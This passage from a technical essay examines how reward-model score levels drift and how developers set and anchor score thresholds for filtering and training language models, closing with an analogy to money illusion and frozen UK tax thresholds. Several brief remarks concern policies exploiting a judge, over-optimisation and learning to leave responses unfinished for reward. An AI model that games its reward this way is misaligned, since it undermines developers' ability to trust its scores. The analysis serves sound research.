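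When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's reference mean, the average rating fell because 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses were replaced. The responses that left the selection had average ratings of 3.15 to 3.31, and their replacements only 2.65 to 2.92. The subtraction had removed real differences between prompts along with any arbitrary ones. On an instruction-following test, where a program checks whether each response obeys its instructions, subtracting the mean also lowered compliance among the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points.

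However, differences between prompts made up more of the variance in scores than in human ratings. On HelpSteer, the share was 45 to 65 percent for 18 reward models and AI judges, compared with 26 percent for human ratings, or 32 to 42 percent after adjusting for noise in the ratings.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. Scores for responses to the same original prompt still clustered together, but the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average rating fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of a prompt's average score that tracks ratings seems to depend on how well the responses fit the prompt, while much of the clustering comes from other things the responses share, such as their subject.

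The medians that Kalayci and colleagues report therefore probably reflect both real differences and arbitrary offsets. The proportions are unknown because they used different reward models.

### Filtering training data

Developers also use scores to choose which responses to train on, a practice that two methods from 2023 made common. RAFT repeatedly samples responses, keeps the high-scoring ones and fine-tunes the policy on them (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) separates sampling from training. The policy first writes a large set of responses, which the developer can then filter and train on over several rounds (*Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite*, 2024).

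ReST raises its threshold from one round to the next, so the policy trains on smaller and higher-scoring subsets. If the reward model stays frozen, a higher threshold is always at least as strict. With thresholds of 0.7 and then 0.8, a response that scores 0.75 is in the first subset but not the second. If the developer retrained the reward model between rounds and all scores rose by 0.1, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would not change which responses passed.

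*Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a simplified form of ReST to mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The filter separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and that distinction doesn't change when a model is retrained.

*FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into question-and-answer pairs for training and filters them with an absolute score threshold. A small AI judge rates each pair from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and the developers keep pairs that score at least 4.

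*Bagpiper* (2026), a project on audio models, also uses an absolute cut-off, keeping training examples whose average score on five criteria is above 3. The effect of this cut-off depends on the judge. It kept 75 percent of the examples with one large language model as the judge and all of them with another.

| Judge | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.38 | 75% |
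| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.94 | 100% |

Both judges scored the same examples against the same written criteria, so written criteria do not guarantee that judges will score at the same level. The first judge's scores are also close together. If they all fell by 0.19, the median example would be at the cut-off, and the rule would keep about half the examples instead of three-quarters.

Other projects keep a chosen share of the data instead. *DEFT* (2026) ranks its examples by a score that tends to be low when a response contains a lot of information about human preferences, and keeps the lowest-scoring subset.

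Methods that train on pairs of outputs can filter the pairs by the gap in score. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe another network's internal activity in words, samples eight descriptions of each input. It pairs the highest-scoring eligible description with the lowest-scoring one and keeps the pair only if the gap is more than 0.2. Adding a constant to every score would not change which pairs pass this filter, but changing the scale could. For example, halving every score would remove all pairs with gaps between 0.2 and 0.4.

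*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also avoids relying on the scale of the scores, by ranking pairs by score difference and discarding a fixed percentage from the bottom. It finds that how the difference is measured hardly matters when the filter removes 20 or 40 percent of the pairs. Removing 90 percent made performance much worse on both benchmarks, apparently because the model also needs to learn from pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart.

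| Rule | Same shift for every prompt | Different shift for each prompt | All scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scores above 3 | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Keep the top 30% of all responses | Same result | Can change | Same result |
| Keep the top 30% for each prompt | Same result | Same result | Same result |
| Keep pairs with a gap above 0.2 | Same result | Same result | Can change |
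| Keep the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps | Same result | Same result | Same result |

Rules that ignore the absolute level of a score also discard any information it contains. Keeping the top 30 percent of answers to each prompt retains the best of a bad set and discards most of a good one. It is less certain whether that harms a model trained on the data. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between policies trained on data filtered with and without subtracting reference means. Liu and colleagues also describe a finding that higher scores don't always mean better training data. Solutions rewritten by a stronger model can score well but be less useful for training a small model than solutions closer to the small model's own style.

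### Conditions for a valid threshold

A fixed threshold can be trusted if the developer has checked it against labels and if the reward model, prompt mix and policy have not changed since.

Retraining the reward model breaks the requirement that it stay frozen, because both the score levels and the gaps between scores can change. Labels such as "unsafe" describe the responses rather than their scores, so the developer can score the same labelled responses with the new version and choose a new cut-off without relabelling anything. In the example with a shift of 0.5, this would move the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.23. If scores have shifted by different amounts on different prompts, there may be no single cut-off that restores the old precision and recall, but rescoring will at least let the developer see the problem.

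Even with a frozen reward model, a fixed threshold can accept a different share of responses when the prompts or responses change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold for each reward model that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. In the other half, it kept 26 to 35 percent for five of the six models. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different prompts and responses, it kept 46 to 60 percent. Some of the increase could reflect better responses, but the two datasets used different annotators and rating procedures, so comparing their ratings can't show whether it does. A separate threshold, chosen to limit the share of unhelpful responses among those accepted, transferred better. For four of the six models, that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value.

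Training the policy changes its responses by design, which can make a score threshold unreliable even if the reward model judges the new responses equally well. In Meta's safety data, 18 percent of the pairs had one unsafe response and 35 percent had two, so about 44 percent of the responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 at the 0.15 cut-off imply that about 5 percent of safe responses scored below it. Training could then reduce the unsafe share to 5 percent while leaving safe and unsafe responses each as likely to fall below the cut-off as before.

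| Per 1,000 responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 440 | 50 |
| Unsafe responses below 0.15 | 242 | 28 |
| Safe responses below 0.15 | 30 | 51 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Most of the responses below the cut-off are now safe, though the scores have not shifted. Llama 2 itself changed in this direction after safety training, when the policy's safety scores rose and fewer of them were near zero. Over-optimisation can cause further errors among the responses that pass.

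Labels also go out of date when the policy changes, because the new policy may no longer write the responses they describe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practical guide to fast decision-making models, lists this drift among the obstacles to converting reward-model scores into probabilities. Another obstacle is that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, so a developer may need separate labels, and perhaps separate cut-offs, for different kinds of prompt.

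After training the policy, the developer needs to label a sample of its new responses, because rescoring old ones does not solve this problem. The sample needs to include some responses that the threshold rejects, so that the developer can measure recall. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 6 of 300 accepted responses turn out to be unsafe, the estimated failure rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 4 percent. A project that alternates between policy training and reward-model retraining needs new labels and a new threshold in each round.

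## Ways to give a score of zero a meaning

An anchor ties a score, usually zero, to something outside the reward model, so that a developer can set thresholds relative to it. Some anchors are only conventions, like setting a price index to 100 in a chosen year. Others require people to judge whether a response is acceptable, helpful or correct, and same-prompt comparisons don't collect those judgments.

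### Penalties that centre the scores

A common convention is that scores should average zero. Developers enforce it by adding a penalty to the pairwise loss. For their ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues used the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

penalty = η × (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))²

Here η sets the strength of the penalty. If two responses score 6 and 4, the square of their sum is 100. Subtracting 5 from both scores gives 1 and −1, which removes the penalty but leaves the gap at 2. Zero now marks the midpoint between the two responses that the judge compared, so a pair can score 1 and −1 whether both responses are excellent or both are dangerous.

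*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser version called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. The penalty is the square of the mean score over a batch, which is the group of comparisons that the reward model processes in one training step. If the responses to prompt A score 6 and 4 and those to prompt B score −4 and −6, a batch of these two pairs has no penalty, although the offsets differ by 10. Random batches rarely balance exactly, so differences between offsets still add some penalty. If half of all pairs have a mean score of 5 and half have a mean of −5, the penalty averages 0.25 in random batches of 100 pairs. A penalty on each pair's squared mean would average 25.

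Hong and colleagues designed the penalty to reduce over-optimisation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, only one of which was trained with the penalty. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with another model's. The benchmark's scores are corrected to remove the advantage of long answers.

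| Policy | Average response length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper's abstract describes these results as a 40 percent reduction in length and a 7 percent increase in win rate. The reduction is relative to the policy before reinforcement learning, while the increase is relative to the ordinary reward model's win rate of 8.41 percent, a difference of 0.61 percentage points.

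The level of the scores can't explain either result, because the training algorithm compared each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which cancels the prompt offset. The penalised reward model must therefore have produced different gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt than the ordinary model did. On a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, the penalised model ranked 52.1 percent of the hardest pairs correctly, compared with 47.8 percent for the ordinary model, but it ranked fewer easy pairs correctly, at 85.0 percent compared with 88.4 percent. Overall accuracy was nearly the same.

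The penalty that Hong and colleagues define pulls every score in a batch by the same amount, in proportion to the batch mean. They argue that it pulls each extreme score towards zero, but that effect would come from penalising the average squared score instead, which also shrinks the gaps between scores. It is therefore unclear what produced the improvement. *BaseReward* (2025), a project on reward models for images and text, tried a similar penalty at several strengths and left it out of its default training.

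A centring penalty keeps each retrained reward model's average score at roughly zero, but each average is taken over a different set of responses. If the policy has improved between rounds, the new training data contains better responses. A response that used to score zero may now score −1, even though neither the response nor judges' opinion of it has changed. A threshold of zero would then accept only responses better than the average in the latest training data.

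### Subtracting the score of a reference response

Another convention is to choose a reference response for each prompt and subtract its score:

relative score = r(x, y) − r(x, reference)

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt cancels any prompt offset exactly. A relative score of zero then means the reward model predicts that judges would split evenly between the response and the reference. A relative score of 1 means it predicts that 73 percent of judges would prefer the response, so a threshold of 1 has a definite meaning on every prompt.

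The subtraction also passes on any error in the reference's score. If the reward model scores the reference 1 point too low, every other response to that prompt gains a point. Averaging the scores of twelve references would make such errors about 3.5 times smaller if they were independent, but would not reduce errors that all twelve share. Zero would then mean the references' average score, which might not match the score of any single response.

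A relative score doesn't show whether the reference is any good. A response that scores zero is probably correct if the reference correctly names the capital of Peru, but it may be just as wrong as the reference if the reference is a difficult proof with a fatal error. Developers can use references written by skilled people, but they need one for each prompt. This is practical for filtering a fixed dataset, but a chatbot that keeps receiving new prompts would have to generate its own references, which would tend to be worse on harder prompts.

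Zero keeps its meaning after retraining if the developer keeps the same reference responses and rescores them with the new reward model. A response's score may still change, because retraining can change the gap between it and the reference.

### Letting annotators reject every response

In an ordinary comparison, annotators have to pick a winner even if both responses are useless. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets them reject every response instead. Rho and Lee call rejection the "outside option", a term from economic models of choice, where a shopper can leave without buying anything.

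In their model, a response to prompt x has a value V, and rejecting all the responses has a value C(x), which represents the annotator's standard for that prompt. Random noise changes each value a little on each occasion, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, chosen because the difference between two such noise terms has the same logistic distribution as in the Bradley-Terry model. The score of response i is R_i = V_i − C(x), so rejection has a score of zero. With J responses on offer, the probabilities are

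P(choose response i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R_i = log[P(choose response i) / P(reject all)]

A score is therefore the log-odds that an annotator chooses the response rather than rejecting everything. The table shows why this fixes the absolute level of the scores. Both scores are 2 points higher in the second column than in the first.

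| Annotator's choice | Scores of 1 and −1 | Scores of 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| Second response | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| Reject both | 24.5% | 4.2% |

Annotators choose the first response 7.4 times as often as the second in both columns, so ordinary comparisons could not distinguish the columns, but the share of rejections does. An annotator who sees a single response with a score of zero has a 50 percent chance of accepting it. A developer who wants responses that annotators would accept 90 percent of the time can set a threshold of 2.2.

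The standard C(x) can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect annotators to be stricter about a factual question than a creative one. Two responses to different prompts that both score zero are therefore equally borderline, but one may be much more useful than the other.

The model also assumes that the odds of choosing a response rather than rejecting them all don't depend on which other responses are shown. This fails when the responses are near copies. Suppose annotators accept a response half the time when they see it alone, which gives it a score of zero. If they see it with a near copy, the model predicts that they will reject both only a third of the time. But someone who dislikes the first response will probably dislike its copy, so the real rate may stay near one half. Fitting the model to a rate of one half would give each response a score of about −0.69. Rho and Lee consider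 the assumption tolerable in their setting but accept that similar responses would require a more complex noise model.

### Rebalancing the data moves the zero

Machine-learning developers often rebalance a dataset when one outcome is much more common than the others. With an outside option, this changes what zero means. If Q is an outcome's true share of the choices and H its share after rebalancing, Rho and Lee show that the fitted score becomes

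R′_i = R_i + log(H_i / Q_i) − log(H_reject / Q_reject)

Suppose annotators see two responses at a time, choose each one 20 percent of the time and reject both 60 percent of the time. The developer discards rejections until the three outcomes are equally common. The formula adds log(0.333/0.2) − log(0.333/0.6) = 1.10 to every score. A response with a true score of −1.10, which annotators would accept a quarter of the time, now scores zero.

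The gaps between responses don't change, so a test of pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem. Rho and Lee recommend leaving the shares unchanged and treating them as information about the policy. A high rejection rate suggests the policy needs improvement. If annotators almost never reject anything, the outside option provides little information about the level.

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) could give a similar signal by marking a pair "Neither response is valid", but the developers excluded these judgements from the data. Under Rho and Lee's formula, discarding every rejection is the extreme case, in which rejections can no longer set the level of the scores.

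### An anchored zero and best-of-N

Rho and Lee tested their method on film reviews with simulated annotators. They trained a 270-million-parameter language model to continue reviews in a positive tone, then gave it the openings of negative reviews. A separate sentiment classifier supplied each continuation's true score, from −1 for clearly negative to 1 for clearly positive, with zero as the boundary between unacceptable and acceptable. To simulate an annotator choosing between two continuations and rejecting both, they added random noise to the score of each option and recorded the highest as the choice. They then trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

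A false acceptance is a selected response that the reward model scores above zero but whose true score is below zero. On 1,000 new prompts, there were 104 false acceptances with one response per prompt and 210 with best-of-32, even though the average true score was higher with best-of-32.

More sampling causes this problem because best-of-N tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose every response to a hard prompt is unacceptable, and the reward model wrongly scores 3 percent of them above zero. A single response has a 3 percent chance of passing a threshold of zero, but the chance that at least one of 32 independent responses passes is 62 percent.

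Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with N. They first identify hard prompts, for which the policy seems to produce acceptable responses less than 5 percent of the time, and collect the scores of its responses to them. If F(t) is the share of those scores at or below t, the threshold τ for N responses satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0)

The left side is the chance that all N responses score at or below τ, and the right side is the chance that a single response scores at or below zero. In the 3 percent example with N = 32, only about one response in a thousand can exceed τ.

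| Number of responses | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.260 | 0.380 | 0.599 | 0.698 | 0.748 |

In the main test, the system generated 16 responses and stopped if the best one scored above 0.599. Otherwise it generated another 16 and required the best of all 32 to score above 0.748. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Rho and Lee also report that precision, the share of accepted responses that were acceptable, rose from 88.0 to 94.3 percent. These percentages don't fit the counts, since 210 false acceptances among at most 1,000 accepted responses would put precision no higher than 79 percent.

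Zero had the same meaning throughout this experiment, but the right threshold depended on how many responses the system generated. An anchor defines what a single response's score means, while best-of-N applies the threshold to the highest of many imperfect scores.

The simulated annotators also applied the same fixed standard to every prompt, so the test provides no evidence about how consistently people use the option to reject. Another weakness is that the reward model is used to identify the hard prompts. If the model overrates most of the bad responses to a prompt, the calibration will leave that prompt out.

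A score of zero keeps its definition when developers retrain the reward model, as long as annotators can still reject every response they are shown and nobody rebalances the data. If developers retrain the model on ordinary comparisons alone, the loss no longer fixes the absolute level of the scores.

### Ratings of single responses

A rating places one response on a scale without comparing it to another. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for individual responses don't have a free prompt offset, a constant that can be added to every score for a prompt without changing the loss. A typical loss for ratings is the squared difference between the score and the rating. If a model's errors average zero, adding c to all its scores increases the average loss by c².

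Wang and colleagues compared this method, called regression, with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4, then said which of the two responses to a prompt was better and by how much. All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

| Training method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
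| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
| Regression, then the weighted Bradley-Terry loss | 93.7% |

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, not whether the scores themselves are accurate. The result shows that a developer can train a reward model on ratings without making it worse at ranking responses. Ratings do miss some small differences. In 45.5 percent of pairs with the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one response, which may be why training on both ratings and preferences worked best.

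In the regression model, zero means "not helpful", 3 "mostly helpful" and 4 "perfectly helpful". Wang and colleagues therefore recommend this model for filtering training data with an absolute threshold, and say that Bradley-Terry scores suit only relative filtering. They call the regression scores "well-calibrated" because the scores usually stay between 0 and 4, but staying in that range does not show that responses scored 3 are mostly helpful.

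The best reward model from Wang and colleagues also shows that further training can easily remove this meaning. They started with the regression model, trained it with the pairwise loss, and extrapolated the resulting change in its parameters. The final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A threshold of 3 would have accepted mostly helpful responses before these steps and none of the benchmark's responses after them.

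### Labels that fix the sign

Safe RLHF, a 2023 training method, used a simpler absolute label. Annotators compared two responses for harmfulness and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. The cost model trained on this data gives more harmful responses higher scores. Besides the usual pairwise term, its loss has a term for each label that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe.

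Suppose two unsafe responses have costs of 2 and 1. With a logistic loss, the label terms add up to 0.44. Subtracting 3 from both costs would leave the pairwise term unchanged but raise the label terms to 3.44, because both costs would be negative, which would wrongly classify the responses as safe.

The labels have to be real judgements about each response. Hong and colleagues tested a loss with similar extra terms but no safety labels. It pushes the chosen response's score above zero and the rejected response's score below zero, even when both are good or both are bad. Reward models trained with it were consistently less accurate than ordinary Bradley-Terry models.

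If developers retrain a cost model with new safety labels, zero still marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, though that boundary can move if the annotators or their definition of "unsafe" change. A cost of 2 has a less stable meaning because the labels record only which side of the boundary a response is on.

### Ordinal models

An ordinal model predicts ordered categories, such as "bad", "normal" and "good", by dividing a numerical scale at cut-points. These cut-points can fix the level of reward-model scores only if they divide the scores themselves rather than the gaps between them.

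*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies cut-points to the gap between two responses' scores. Annotators label how much better one response is than the other. A fitted model might associate gaps between 0.5 and 2 with "slightly better" and larger gaps with "significantly better". The predicted label depends only on the gap, so all the scores for a prompt can still be shifted by any constant. The cut-points may not fix the scale either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the scores put every training pair in its correct category, the best-fitting scores and cut-points can grow without limit unless the developer adds regularisation.

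*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies its categories to single responses. As in RewardVerse, the score is an average of digits weighted by a language model's probabilities, but here the digits run from 1 to 9. The basic version trains only on comparisons, raising the probability that the chosen response gets a higher digit than the rejected one. This doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, because ratings of 3 and 2, each given with probability 1, fit a comparison as well as ratings of 8 and 7 given with the same certainty.

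A second version adds a quality label to each response. Training then moves the ratings of bad responses towards 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. On RewardBench, the labels lowered the expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The table shows this for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Expected calibration error |
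|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| Comparisons only | 10.6% |
| Comparisons and quality labels | 5.2% |

Training on comparisons alone removed more than half of the error, which supports the evidence from RewardVerse that relative training can improve the level of scores when the output format already has a meaning. Adding the labels then halved the remaining error. In a separate test, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained only on comparisons generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5, and adding the labels moved most scores into the top and bottom thirds of the scale. The test contained no borderline responses, which a threshold is most likely to misclassify.

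A developer could choose different boundaries between the three ranges. The boundaries get their meaning from the quality labels, so a retrained model also needs quality labels, based on the same definitions of good and bad.

### Calibration while the policy changes

A developer can also leave a judge as it is and convert its output into a probability. This is what Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, do for mathematics problems. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, reads a problem and a response and gives a probability p that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. The reward is

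reward = σ(a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b)

The number a scales the judge's log-odds, and b shifts them. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze them and used the reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They checked each of the policy's 25,600 training answers against an answer key, so they could measure the calibration as the policy changed.

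The expected calibration error over the run was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same language model's ordinary next-word probabilities and the same calibration procedure. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 training steps. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the average reward would have risen above the true accuracy.

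The policy's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, almost the same as when the answer key was the reward. This doesn't show that an accurate level helps training, because the algorithm subtracted the mean reward for each prompt, which removes the level, and the 1.3-point advantage over the less calibrated judge was within the noise.

The calibration was worse when the policy trained only on problems it usually failed. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. Part of the reason may be that correct answers were less common than in the data used for calibration, where 36 percent were correct. If the judge's scores for correct and wrong answers had kept the same distributions, the drop from 36 to 17 percent would mean that an answer with a reward of 0.5 had a 27 percent chance of being correct.

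Accuracy at a given score also varied by subject. Before calibration, 87 percent of the mathematics answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 74 percent of the programming answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge can't detect some errors in code without running it. Refitting a and b on 100 programming answers lowered the calibration error for programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

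They also tested reading an ordinary reward model's score as a probability, by applying the logistic function to the scores of a public model trained on 26 million preference pairs. On one set of answers, this gave 0.90, although only 47 percent were correct. The logistic function of a response's score gives the probability that it beats a response scoring zero, not the probability that it is correct.

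### Changes in raters' standards

One objection is that absolute labels replace the reward model's arbitrary level with the annotators' own. Pairwise comparisons cancel some differences between annotators. Someone who rates everything a point too high still prefers the same response, because the extra point applies to both. But leniency does affect ratings and rejections, so the level can change when a company hires new annotators or the old ones become more demanding.

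Suppose half the annotators are strict and accept a response 20 percent of the time, and half are lenient and accept it 80 percent of the time. Overall they accept it half the time, so it scores zero in Rho and Lee's model, even though neither group is evenly split on it. If lenient annotators later make up three-quarters of the pool, the same response's acceptance rate rises to 65 percent and its score to 0.62.

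The same problem affects AI judges. In *Bagpiper*, two of them gave very different ratings to the same audio examples under identical criteria. Annotators also disagree when they compare responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, their agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and excluding pairs with wide disagreement or no clear preference. Agreement on helpfulness ratings in the original dataset was 0.79, so people can rate single responses fairly consistently, at least within one project.

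With absolute labels, a developer can also measure a change in standards by mixing a fixed set of old responses into each new round of annotation, without telling the annotators which ones they are. If the acceptance rate for these responses rises from 50 to 65 percent, the annotators have become more lenient, and raising the threshold by about 0.6 would roughly restore the old standard. For questions with a checkable answer, the developer can use an answer key, which doesn't depend on anyone's leniency.

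Relabelling old responses shows that the standard has moved, but the developer still has to decide which standard the threshold should follow. Restoring the old one isn't always right. Annotators may have become stricter because they have learned to spot a dangerous error, or because users now expect more from a chatbot.

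## Whether a fixed score threshold is a form of money illusion

Fisher described money illusion as a failure to notice that a currency changes in value. That description is too loose to show whether trusting a fixed score threshold is the same mistake. The economist Don Patinkin gave a stricter definition in *Money, Interest, and Prices* (1956), but he wrote about households and money, so applying his definition to reward models is an inference, not a published finding.

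### Patinkin's definition

Under Patinkin's definition, a person is free of money illusion if the amounts they want to buy and sell depend only on relative prices and real wealth. Real wealth is the quantity of goods that a person's wealth, including their cash, would buy.

Suppose a household has $200 in cash. The table compares two ways in which all prices and wages could double.

| | Before | Prices and wages double | Prices, wages and cash double |
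|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf of bread | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| Hour's wage | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Household's cash | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| Loaves the cash would buy | 50 | 25 | 50 |

If the cash doubles too, the household can afford what it could before and has no reason to change what it buys. If the cash stays at $200, relative prices are still the same, but the household is poorer and should respond. In *On Professor Patinkin's Money, Interest, and Prices*, a critique prepared for a Cambridge seminar in 1957–58, Spaventa (2025) identifies this as the difference between Patinkin's definition and the traditional one. A household that ignored the fall in the value of its cash would be suffering from money illusion.

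Economists call this response the real balance effect because they call money holdings "balances." Fischer (1991) explains its size in *Money, Interest, and Prices*, a review of Patinkin's book. The household would need $400 to hold 50 loaves' worth of cash again. But it is poorer, so it aims for somewhat less, perhaps $360, and spends less on goods until it has that much.

The real balance effect also complicates Shafir and colleagues' survey question about buying an armchair after all pay and prices had risen by a quarter. Respondents with large cash savings would have had good reason to say they were less likely to buy the chair.

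### Why relative prices don't determine the price level

Patinkin argued in 1949 that a theory in which people respond only to relative prices cannot explain the level of prices. *Notes on monetary theory for microeconomists* (Volij, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose supply equals demand for every good at some set of prices. If both depend only on relative prices, doubling every price changes neither, so every market still balances.

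If the markets for all goods balance, the market for money must balance too, because everything people plan to spend or add to their cash must come from something they plan to sell or from cash they already have. The doubled prices are therefore also an equilibrium, as are prices multiplied by any other positive number. In Patinkin's words, "absolute prices appear nowhere in the system".

The argument has the same form as the one about adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores. In both cases, the conditions that are supposed to determine the numbers contain only ratios or differences.

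Patinkin's contemporaries disputed whether earlier economists had made the mistake. Hickman (1950), in *The determinacy of absolute prices in classical economic theory*, argued that Patinkin had misunderstood their assumptions, and Wassily Leontief also thought Patinkin's argument was wrong. According to Fischer, later critics showed that a theory could determine relative prices in one part and the price level in another without contradiction. Patinkin replied that such a theory did not explain what forces would move prices from one level to another.

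Patinkin's solution was to let demand depend on both prices and money holdings. If prices double but money holdings do not, people spend less, goods go unsold and prices fall back. The higher prices can last only if money holdings double too, so the quantity of money fixes the price level.

Volij offers a simpler example, in which the government owns some goods and money is useful only for buying them. If people hold $200 in total and the government has 50 loaves, a loaf must cost $4. If they hold $400, it must cost $8. An anchor similarly sets the level of a reward model's scores. For instance, letting annotators reject every response gives them something outside the set of responses to compare with.

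Patinkin's demand for an account of the forces that determine the price level also applies to reward-model scores. If a reward model's scores are all 2 points too high, a loss based on ratings pushes them down, but the pairwise loss does not.

### When the score level has real effects

The fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses resembles the household's $200. If the scores of finished responses fall below −1, a policy that learns to leave responses unfinished is responding to a real change in its rewards. Calling this money illusion would wrongly attribute a fault in the reward to the policy.

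How a shift enters the rewards matters as much as its size. Lucas (1996) makes a similar point about money in his *Nobel Lecture*. In a simple economy where people work when young and spend when old, a steadily growing money supply has no real effects if each person receives new money in proportion to what they have earned. If everyone receives the same amount, the new money dilutes the return from working, and people work less. Likewise, adding 5 points to every response is harmless under GRPO, but adding 5 points only to finished responses changes what the policy learns.

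A developer can therefore adapt Patinkin's test to any rule that uses scores by shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, along with any penalties, limits and reference scores stated in the same units. The decisions should stay the same. If the developer shifts the scores but not a penalty, the decisions may change for good reason.

A fixed threshold is hard to classify under this test because it is a number in score units. When the scores change scale, adjusting the threshold to match preserves every decision, while keeping it fixed changes the decisions. Whether anyone is then under an illusion depends on why the threshold wasn't adjusted.

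### Misreading a score and failing to index a rule

A shift in the level of scores can lead to two different errors. Suppose a retrained reward model scores every response 1 point higher, so the average rises from 2 to 3. A developer might wrongly conclude that the responses have improved. Even a developer who understands the shift might leave the acceptance threshold at 3, although that threshold is now outdated.

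A rule can go out of date even when everyone reads it correctly, as income tax in the United Kingdom shows. Most people pay nothing on the first £12,570 of annual income and, outside Scotland, 40 percent on income above £50,270. *Follow the numbers*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that these thresholds have not changed since April 2021. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, calculated that indexing would have raised them to £15,480 and £62,080 in 2025–26.

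A worker in England might have earned £48,000 when the freeze began and then seen their pay rise by 23.5 percent, about as much as the thresholds would have risen if they had been indexed.

| | At the start | 2025–26, frozen thresholds | 2025–26, indexed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £48,000 | £59,280 | £59,280 |
| Income tax | £7,086 | £11,144 | £8,760 |
| Tax as a share of pay | 14.8% | 18.8% | 14.8% |

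The worker's pay before tax buys no more than it used to, but the tax takes a larger share of it. If the worker turns down overtime because the government now takes 40 percent of the extra pay instead of 20 percent, that is a sensible response to a real change.

The estimated revenue from the freeze grew although the thresholds did not change. According to the OBR's *Personal allowance and higher rate threshold freeze*, forecast revenue for 2025–26 rose from £8.2 billion in March 2021 to £13.0 billion that October. ICAEW reports a later estimate of £26.8 billion. Higher inflation had widened the gap between the frozen thresholds and the levels they would have reached with indexing.

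Successive governments knew this when they extended the freeze, though some taxpayers may misunderstand its effect. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Personal tax and benefits* (2025) explains that indexing was due to resume in April 2028, until the government postponed it to April 2031. Professional Adviser's *Budget 26* (2026) reported that the October 2026 Budget kept the later date. By 2030–31, the freeze will have brought 5.2 million more people into income tax. Which?'s *Income tax band freeze extended by three years* reports the OBR's estimate that it will have moved 4.8 million into the 40 percent band.

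The share of taxpayers above a frozen threshold is a poor measure of the effect of inflation alone. International Business Times UK's *Income Tax Warning* (2026) reports an OBR forecast that the share paying the higher or additional rate will rise from 15 percent in 2021–22 to 24 percent in 2030–31. Part of such a rise can come from people whose earnings outpaced prices and who might have crossed an indexed threshold too. The estimates of 5.2 and 4.8 million avoid this problem because they compare the freeze with what would have happened without it. A developer who sees the share of accepted responses rise from 15 to 24 percent faces the same ambiguity and can resolve it by counting how many would have passed an indexed threshold.

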